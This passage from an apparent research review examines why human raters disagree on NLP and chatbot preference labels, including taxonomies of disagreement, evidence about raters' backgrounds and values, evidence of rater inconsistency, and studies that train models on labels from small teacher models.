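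In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an analysis of the same collection, 83% of responses contained just one label, although raters could choose several. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than each person's uncertainty. The repeated labels in *Consistency is Key* suggest some caution. Raters there changed more than a quarter of their answers to similar questions, so a rater who chooses a single label might not choose it again.

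Raters' reasons for their preferences would expose some mistakes much better than others. If a rater chose an answer because they thought its date was right, they can discover that the date was wrong. But a rater who chose an answer because it was short has no such fact to check, and will probably stand by the choice even if it resulted from their mood at the time.

### Predicting disagreement from background and values

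If raters disagree because of who they are, information about them should help predict their labels. A useful sign of such disagreement is polarization, in which members of one group agree on one label and members of another group agree on a different one. Jha's comparison of experts with crowdworkers relied on polarization. Basile and colleagues point out that raters can disagree without being polarized.

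Ivey and colleagues built their NUTMEG method on this idea. It assumes that each group of raters has one true label for every item, and that a rater either gives the group's label or answers carelessly. It estimates each group's view and each rater's reliability from the pattern of labels. In simulations, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everybody.

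The assumption that each group holds one view is also the method's main weakness, because a careful rater who disagrees with others of the same age or ethnicity looks careless. The method also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little, so it could find a modest difference in values where none existed.

Evidence from real safety judgments suggests that raters' backgrounds matter less than one might expect. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied four collections of labels for hate speech, toxic language and offensive language. They estimated the effects of raters' characteristics, hundreds of text features, and combinations of the two, using a statistical model that gave each rater and each text a separate baseline.

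The separate baselines matter because labels from the same person are not independent evidence about a group. If five older raters each label 50 comments, an analysis that ignores who gave each label treats them as 250 independent observations of older people. But the labels come from only five people, one of whom may simply be strict.

In the two datasets that the researchers analyzed in full, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own. Most of the clear effects came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words. One of the datasets, POPQUORN, contains about 13,000 offensiveness ratings by 262 people. An earlier analysis of it, which did not give each rater a separate baseline, had found effects of the raters' backgrounds.

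Some effects of raters' background depended on the text. Hateful words changed older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. Maurer and colleagues also cite Sap and colleagues (2022), who found that more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores than others did to anti-Black statements, but higher scores to texts in African American English. Averaging over all texts could hide this pattern because the two differences point in opposite directions.

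Values may still be important despite these results. The analysis shrank small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it could miss weak ones. More importantly, two people of the same age, gender and education can have very different values, and the analysis treats that difference as part of each person's baseline. Maurer and colleagues do report that attitudes, such as whether a rater thinks hate speech is a problem, play a strong role, though the patterns varied considerably between datasets. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) similarly notes that in earlier work, when information about raters improves predictions, the improvement often comes from learning individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group.

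Some researchers therefore try to use raters' values directly. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the reasons raters gave, by an established list of values, or by raters' backgrounds, which they describe as only a proxy for values. Models that used these groups made better predictions than earlier methods on several tasks, including some involving toxic conversations and preferences.

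However, when they grouped labels by reasons, the model also used the rater's reason for the label it had to predict. A rater who writes that a comment insults a minority has almost revealed the label. The better predictions show that reasons and labels are correlated, but not that knowing a rater's values in advance would have made the disagreement predictable.

Another approach is to predict only whether people will disagree, not who will take which side. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, used arguments that raters had labeled with the human values behind them. One argument for a multi-party system was that it would bring fresh ideas, which a reader could connect with equal opportunity for everyone or with achievement and security. They chose the four raters who had labeled the most arguments in common and the eight most common values from a collection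 of 9,324 arguments and 39 raters.

The researchers tried two methods of identifying arguments that raters disagreed about. The first predicted each rater's labels and looked for differences between them. The second was trained to predict disagreement directly from the text. They scored both with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses disputed arguments or flags undisputed ones. The second method scored 0.80, while the best version of the first scored 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing.

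The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers balanced the training data for the direct method but could not for the other. Still, a score of 0.80 shows that disagreement depended heavily on the text. If raters had flipped labels at the same rate everywhere, no model could have predicted where they would disagree. But a confusing argument causes mistakes as well as differences of opinion. Homayounirad and colleagues counted an argument as subjective if even one rater chose differently, so their model may partly be detecting confusing arguments.

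### One standard or many opinions

None of these tests establishes what the raters were supposed to do. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, so a sincere view is a valid label and the dataset records a range of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single standard that someone else has set, and a label that departs from it is a mistake even if it reflects the rater's sincere view.

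The hate speech experiment with repeated labels was descriptive. The researchers gave raters only a short definition and one example of each kind so that personal views could emerge. Raters agreed on 64% of the texts. The collection's two original labelers reportedly agreed almost perfectly, but the new raters' majority matched the original labels only 72% of the time.

Expertise and supervision seem to make individuals more consistent too. The new raters agreed with their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.49. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran contrast this with a kappa of 0.89 in a project on abusive language, where experts worked under closer supervision.

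Many tasks need a prescribed standard. A company that removes hateful posts should treat the same post the same way whichever moderator is on duty, regardless of the moderators' personal views of what is hateful. For such tasks, the right response to disagreement is to set clear rules and correct departures from them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) propose an intermediate approach, which is to test models only on items where raters largely agree. Basile and colleagues reject this approach because it discards information and hides how difficult the task is.

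However, detailed rules can bring every rater to the same label even if none of them believes it. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Under this rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as evidence that she was located in the capital. High agreement under such a rule shows that raters followed it, but gives little evidence of whether it captures what a reader would understand.

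Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early disagreement over how to design inference tasks. Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 for defining precisely which inferences count, while Manning argued in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people. Most later datasets followed Manning's approach, which made the judgments more natural but left no clear standard for calling an unusual answer wrong.

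The choice of standard can reverse who is right. In the medical project, some experts marked a causal relation between hemophilia and a joint disease because they knew that one causes the other. The sentence said only that a physician had been the first to identify a relationship between them. Crowdworkers, who read more literally, did not mark a causal relation. The experts were right about the medicine, but Aroyo and Welty sided with the crowd because they wanted labels for what sentences express.

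Instructions for rating chatbot answers often mix the two approaches. Ouyang and colleagues set a prescriptive rule on whether helpfulness or truthfulness comes first, but left room for the raters' own values. Ignoring the rule is a mistake, but preferring a warmer tone may only be a matter of taste. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that the same item often contains both disagreement that better design could resolve and disagreement that comes from the raters' identities. On a single preference pair, for example, one rater may miss a false statement while two others notice it and still prefer different answers.

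## Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Most preference datasets publish one label per pair, which hides how often raters disagreed and makes it hard to find out why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and classified the causes of disagreement.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and marked a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters per pair scored each answer's helpfulness separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

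A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The smaller figures are more informative, because a single dissenter can make a pair count as diverging. Suppose four raters have identical preferences, but each picks the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time. At least one will dissent on 34% of pairs. Counting only significant preferences would exclude some of these, but a 39% share of diverging pairs is still weak evidence that people want different things. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain by indifference between two similar answers.

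The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis. Wen and colleagues drew some of their training pairs from HelpSteer2. If they used the public version, that part of their data lacked these contested pairs, and hand tuning still achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only 0.23.

### Ten causes of disagreement

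Zhang and colleagues developed their categories by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. To test the categories, three of the researchers labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. They agreed moderately well. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

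The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The last column lists what might do most to settle each kind of disagreement, and is not part of the original taxonomy.

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20 | 22 | A clearer prompt |
| Verbosity | 38 | 44 | Knowing the user |
| Format | 20 | 32 | Knowing the user |
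| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 | Knowing the user |
| Complexity | 10 | 10 | Knowing the user |
| Refusal over safety | 16 | 0 | A rule set by the developer |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4 | 4 | Checking whether the task is possible |
| Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 | Depends on the reason for refusing |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20 | 0 | A rule set by the developer |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 | Checking the facts |

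Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs have more than one cause of disagreement. The refusal rows probably overlap, since two of them give the reason for a refusal and the other two describe what raters were comparing. Small differences between the datasets are weak evidence of a real difference, because in a sample of 100 pairs chance can easily move a figure of 20% by four points.

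Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer was a 356-word numbered list of factors, and the second was a 53-word explanation that the choice depends on the person. People may prefer the first if they want help deciding and the second if they asked in passing.

For another prompt, the chatbot had to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. In one answer, it introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it imitated the program's command line and waited for instructions. Raters could disagree because they understood the request differently, and another sentence in the prompt would probably have prevented the disagreement.

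A user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected physical discipline altogether, and the other suggested some methods. Raters may understand this request and still disagree about whether a chatbot should fulfill it, so a more precise prompt would help less here than with an ambiguous request.

The error category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, not mistakes by raters. For example, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know number theory could easily miss this kind of mistake, but a stronger student might correct it.

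Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. But their taxonomy has no category for raters' mistakes. If one of the four raters had clicked the wrong necklace answer by accident, the pair would still look like a disagreement about length.

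The researchers also applied their categories only to pairs of answers that raters disagreed about. Answers often differ in length or format even when all raters prefer the same one, so these differences may have little to do with the disagreement. Applying the categories to pairs with high agreement would show whether such differences are more common where raters disagree. Without that comparison, the taxonomy gives plausible reasons for disagreement but does not show how often they caused it.

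### Taste, unclear requests and moral values

In this taxonomy, conflicts over moral or political values fall mainly under refusals. Comparisons that involve a refusal make up at most 25% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref (about 10% of all pairs) and 4% in HelpSteer2 (about 1% of all pairs).

Even these figures may overstate the role of values, because some refusals differ mainly in wording. In one case, a user asked why Latinos are privileged, and both answers challenged the premise. One noted that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and corrected the user. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which may explain why it has so many more disputes about refusals than HelpSteer2.

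Most of the other disagreements concern taste or the meaning of the request, and more information would remove many of them. For example, a user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One answer used the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other described the thought experiment in more general terms. Raters would probably agree more often on the better answer if they knew how much physics the user had studied.

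If the label depends on a known user, the better answer is the one that suits that user, and a strong student may predict it more accurately than a weak teacher. If nothing in the data identifies the user, the student can at best learn what most raters prefer. For some disagreements of taste, the only obstacle to resolving them is therefore that the data doesn't record who is asking.

Refusals are different because they can affect people or animals outside the conversation. Knowing more about the pet owner might show which answer the owner wants, but it wouldn't show whether a chatbot should give it. Developers have to set a rule for such cases, and the student can learn that rule only from the teacher's labels.

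### Values that ordinary answers do not bring out

Conflicts of values may also be rare in preference data because the answers seldom differ in the values they express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but a preference dataset can show this only if it includes both kinds of answer.

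Researchers tested 21 language models on everyday prompts using two dimensions from research on global values. These were traditional and religious values versus secular, rational ones, and "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, versus self-expression. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one reflected survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

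The same team surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers to each. On most prompts, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer of a Llama model.

People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. The same two dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar here because the prompts were everyday, nonpolitical requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing.

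The variation within countries may be partly random. The main analysis excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans preferred 61% of the time. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each dimension averaged only about three choices. The researchers scored the remaining answers 0, 0.5 or 1, so people choosing at random would get scores averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Random choices alone would produce a wide spread with a peak in the middle, which is roughly what the researchers found.

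Evidence from ordinary conversations also suggests that people often choose for reasons other than ethics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall despite rating the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety.

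### Differences between countries and groups

If values or tastes differ between social groups, those groups should prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models separately by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

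Age had a larger effect than politics, which fits a difference in taste better than a conflict of ideology. However, many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preferences could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have given the models different kinds of tasks.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for disagreement where they most expected it. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community.

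Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had averages between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed far more about value alignment, which had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. But the ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing an answer, so what people say they value in a chatbot is a poor guide to how they will judge a particular answer.

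Model rankings in PRISM varied by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These were among the largest differences. Chance probably accounts for some of the variation, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy.

No model came close to being everyone's favorite. In the US sample, participants usually compared four answers in the opening round, so a model chosen at random would have about a 25% chance of being the favorite. The model most likely to win had a 45% chance. Differences between people, between prompts, and between answers from the same model each explain part of this result.

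Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM scores. This seems to conflict with the importance of style in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which removed much of the variation in length. Their analysis also averaged effects across participants, so the effect of numbered lists, for example, would cancel out if some participants liked them and others disliked them.

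In PRISM, each participant rated answers to their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers. Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected alongside their survey, is better suited to comparing raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and 2,582 of its prompts were each judged by at least ten people. Raters explained 44% of their choices, which could help researchers distinguish differences in values from differences in taste.

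Safety judgments offer the most detailed evidence about raters' backgrounds. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. They had 123 Americans rate each one, then removed 19 unreliable raters.

The raters' majority judgment differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Random mistakes would be less likely to favor one side so heavily, which suggests that the expert applied a stricter standard or noticed risks that most raters missed.

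Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed these ratings together with others from the United States and India, covering 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in total. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

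The history of racist violence in the United States makes this difference easy to understand, but a single example is weak statistical evidence. With groups this small, a 34-point gap could arise by chance in one or two of every hundred equally divisive conversations. In the more convincing analysis of the full dataset, race and gender had combined effects, especially among South Asian and East Asian women, and Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. The estimates for Indigenous raters are uncertain because there were only ten.

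Raters' backgrounds therefore seem to affect some safety judgments, though Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so they cannot show how often background matters in ordinary preference pairs.

### Whether raters would accept both answers

A choice between two answers does not show whether the rater would have been happy with either. Two people may choose differently even though each finds both answers acceptable, in which case their disagreement is minor.

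The June 2026 study *Hidden Consensus* investigated this with 20 participants in Malaysia. Its 107 prompts concerned local issues where people's views might depend on culture, religion, language or region. Different language models wrote three answers to each prompt, and three participants judged each answer acceptable or unacceptable. They could accept any number of answers.

Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their 321 responses to prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

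The 79% figure follows from how readily participants accepted answers and does not show that they agreed about which ones were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. If acceptability required unanimous approval, only 21.5% of prompts had more than one acceptable answer.

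Based on the same data, if participants had seen an ordinary preference pair, made up of two of the three answers chosen at random, they would have accepted both answers in an estimated 41% of cases, only one in 48% and neither in 11%. So they would have had a definite reason to choose one answer in about half of the pairs, and the choice would have been a matter of degree in the rest.

A forced choice produces the same label whether the rater would accept either answer or finds one unacceptable, so a student that picks the other answer loses the same accuracy in both cases. Researchers could separate the two cases by also asking raters whether each answer is acceptable. The Malaysian participants did not choose a favorite, so their judgments cannot show how often people who prefer different answers would accept both.

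## Evidence that much of the disagreement is noise

Some preference labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Much of the disagreement between raters would then change if the same people answered again, and would be weak evidence about their values.

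### Opinions formed on the spot

In 1964, Converse found that survey respondents who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others weigh real considerations, but different ones each time. Their choices change when a description gives a 10% mortality rate instead of a 90% survival rate, and they sometimes choose A over B but then score B higher.

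Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also allow for stable differences in how people read a word such as "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Asking a rater the same question twice would not reveal such differences.

Researchers looked for unstable judgments by searching two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored more than once. The datasets were PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

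The PRISM rate is uncertain. The average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, which is possible only if the inconsistent fifth differed by nearly 60 points on average, but the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text differed by an average of only 35. A changed score is also weaker evidence than a changed choice, because PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side. A plain greeting could get 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a rude one without any change in preference.

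PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that were essentially the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Raters' demographics, ideology and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

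The less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is skewed in one direction, unlike ordinary noise. A simpler possibility is that someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 will be very consistent and have a high average, while someone who makes finer distinctions has more room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters could then remove a particular view of harm along with the mistakes.

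### How often raters reverse a choice

Asking people to repeat an actual choice between two answers gives more direct evidence. In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people kept to the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

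If every change was a reversal, the formula that converts agreement into a flip rate gives 20% overall, 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Two people with identical preferences and a 20% flip rate would agree 68% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so this much inconsistency could account for all of their disagreement. Even at a 15% flip rate, four raters with identical preferences would not all agree on 48% of pairs, which is a larger share than the raters in MultiPref diverged on.

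These comparisons are rough because the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 points and the task was unusual. Participants judged pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They may have been less sure how personal an answer should be than whether it was accurate. Each person also saw different pairs, so we don't know how often two people would agree on the same pair.

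People can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of answers for similarity on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Yet different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. One point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale, but these results suggest that people can have stable standards that differ from person to person, even on a question that has little to do with values.

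Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After four of each person's choices, the page asking for their reasons secretly displayed the answer they had rejected. Raters did not object in 91% of the 200 cases. One person had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

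The experiment shows that people will justify a choice they did not make, but not that they would choose differently if asked again. Some participants gave reasons that fit their original answer, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more informative about noise. If their choices and the existing labels were equally noisy, each would have a flip rate of about a third.

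Raters' reading habits also suggest that some disagreements are close calls. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while rereading was more common among raters who agreed. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined pairs with doubtful labels and found several causes, including obvious mistakes, open-ended requests without context, and raters who applied different criteria.

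### A small model in place of the raters

If single human labels are this noisy, a model that has learned from many of them might label new pairs just as well. Tao and Li tested this in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, using about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. They trained a teacher model with 125 million parameters on half of the pairs and had it label the other half. Then they trained larger chatbots on those labels, and identical chatbots on the human labels for the same pairs.

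The chatbots learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO makes a chatbot more likely than a copy saved before this training to write the preferred answer, and less likely to write the rejected one.

A reward model based on Mistral-7B then scored the chatbots' answers to new prompts. A student with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.84 after training on the small model's labels and 4.63 after training on human labels. In five more runs with different splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. Judging by the variances Tao and Li report, this difference is smaller than its standard error. The lead was larger for a Mistral student, at 7.90 to 7.19. But when GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, each kind of training won about half the time for every student. The small model's labels clearly worked as well for training as the human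 ones, but the evidence that they worked better is weak.

The small model agreed with the raters on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the reward model favored the small model's choice 44% of the time and the rater's 56%. GPT-4 showed almost no consistent preference on these pairs. When it judged the same pair ten times, its more frequent answer made up 66% of the total on average, close to the 62% expected from ten coin tosses. On pairs where the small model and the rater agreed, the average was 84%.

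Random errors did far more damage. When Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, the resulting chatbot scored only 3.91, although its labels matched the raters' choices as often as the small model's did. Training a chatbot only on the pairs where the small model had contradicted the rater still raised its score by 1.79 points, while training on the same number of randomly reversed labels lowered it by 0.69. By the reward model's standard, the small model mostly disagreed with the raters on close calls or where the rater had chosen the worse answer.

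Tao and Li argue that accuracy on noisy preference labels is a questionable measure and that their results challenge the gap Burns and colleagues reported. They show that a student can produce equally good answers even if its teacher often disagrees with the raters. But random noise in the test labels leaves the performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged on average, so it does not explain a low PGR.

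### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, asked which of a small model's labels are most useful. They trained a small reward model on 30% of the human labels to act as the teacher. They ranked the remaining pairs by the difference between the teacher's scores for the two answers, then trained a student on only the 30% with the largest difference.

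They measured success as the share of prompts on which another reward model scored the student's answer higher than the answer the student gave before preference training. The OPT student in the table has 1.3 billion parameters, and its teacher has 125 million. The Qwen student has 7 billion, and its teacher has 500 million.

| Student and data | Most confident 30% of labels | All of the small model's labels | Human labels |
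|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, harmlessness | 72.3% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| OPT, helpfulness | 70.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| OPT, both | 67.7% | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 70.6% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 58.7% | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, both | 71.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The most confident labels did best in every row, even though they provided less than a third of the training data. But the best cutoff varied between datasets, and a developer could not know it in advance. Afzali and colleagues therefore propose keeping all the pairs and multiplying the loss on each one by a weight. If the teacher gives its preferred answer the score a and the other answer the score b,

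weight = 2 × (σ(a − b) − 0.5).

Here σ(a − b) is the teacher's Bradley-Terry probability that its preferred answer is better. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, 0.6 gives 0.2, and 0.95 gives 0.9. Pairs whose answers score nearly the same therefore hardly affect the student. In one such pair, both answers are "You're welcome", yet the dataset records a human preference between them. Weighting raised the average win rate across the table's six rows from 68% with the 30% cutoff to 72%.

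Afzali and colleagues also trained students with 13 and 14 billion parameters on Anthropic's data, summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback, using three versions of the training loss. Training on the small model's weighted labels beat training on the original labels in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 points. Without weights, the small model's labels did about as well as the originals. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the weighted labels led by about 4 points on average.

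UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4. The weighted method led by an average of 3.0 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 points on the two datasets with human labels, so its advantage does not seem to depend on human raters having different values.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, however. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once. Their standard deviations come from splitting the test set into three parts, so they do not include variation between training runs, and many are as large as the leads. Their figures for human labels also conflict. For the OPT student on the combined data, the table gives 64.4%, but another comparison that appears to use the same setup gives 71.5%. For Qwen, the two figures are 61.8% and 71.1%. If the higher figures are used, training on the most confident 30% of labels would do worse than training on human labels for OPT and about as well for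 Qwen.

The win rates also have different baselines. Before preference training, each student learned to imitate the answers that its own set of labels marked as better. A student could therefore have a higher win rate partly because it started from a weaker model.

### Training on pairs that raters agree about

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected pairs by how much the raters agreed instead of by a model's confidence. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from summary comparisons that several people had judged. The sets contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, pairs with a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

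The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.74 for the model trained on the spread, 0.51 for the high-agreement model and 0.09 for the low-agreement model. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model did best, at 0.75, but the model trained on the spread reached 0.35. The models seem to have learned more about factual errors from clear pairs and more about which content matters from contested ones.

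The poor results with low-agreement pairs fit the noise explanation but do not prove it. One pair in the data had 11 votes for each summary, so its label would be arbitrary whether the raters were guessing or had opposite tastes. The success of the spread also counts against discarding contested pairs. A pair that divides raters 60 to 40 still gives some information about what most people prefer, which may be why weighting worked better than a cutoff for Afzali and colleagues.

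The original summary study offers better evidence of noise. According to Gooding and Mansoor, its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. That rise would make sense if most disagreements came from one person overlooking a detail. It may not hold for raters in general, though, because colleagues on the same project can defer to each other and tend to share a standard.

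### Why the averages fit both explanations

If much of the disagreement is noise, a single label contains one rater's slips, but a model trained on thousands of labels mainly learns what they have in common. Wu found that randomly flipping 10% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Errors on close calls may be more harmful. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

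The noise reading fits Tao and Li's numbers surprisingly well. The 63% agreement in the project behind Anthropic's data implies a flip rate of about 24.5%, so a human label would be right 75.5% of the time. If the small model matches human labels on 60.6% of pairs, its own accuracy a follows from

0.606 = 0.245 + (1 − 2 × 0.245) × a, which gives a = 0.71.

The small model would then be nearly as accurate as a rater, which would explain why both sets of labels produced similar chatbots. The small model would be right and the rater wrong on 0.71 × 0.245, or about 17%, of all pairs. That is 44% of the pairs on which they disagreed, the same share on which the reward model agreed with the small model. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes independent errors and a reward model that is never wrong.

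However, stable minority preferences would produce the same figures as mistakes, and the small model would average those away too.

One of Tao and Li's examples shows how hard it is to tell noise from a real preference. A user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The rater preferred an answer that asked what the user meant, while the small model gave a higher rank to one that listed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The reward model scored the list 6.82 and the question 3.25, and Tao and Li consider the list better. But a person who likes a chatbot to clarify vague requests might choose the question every time.

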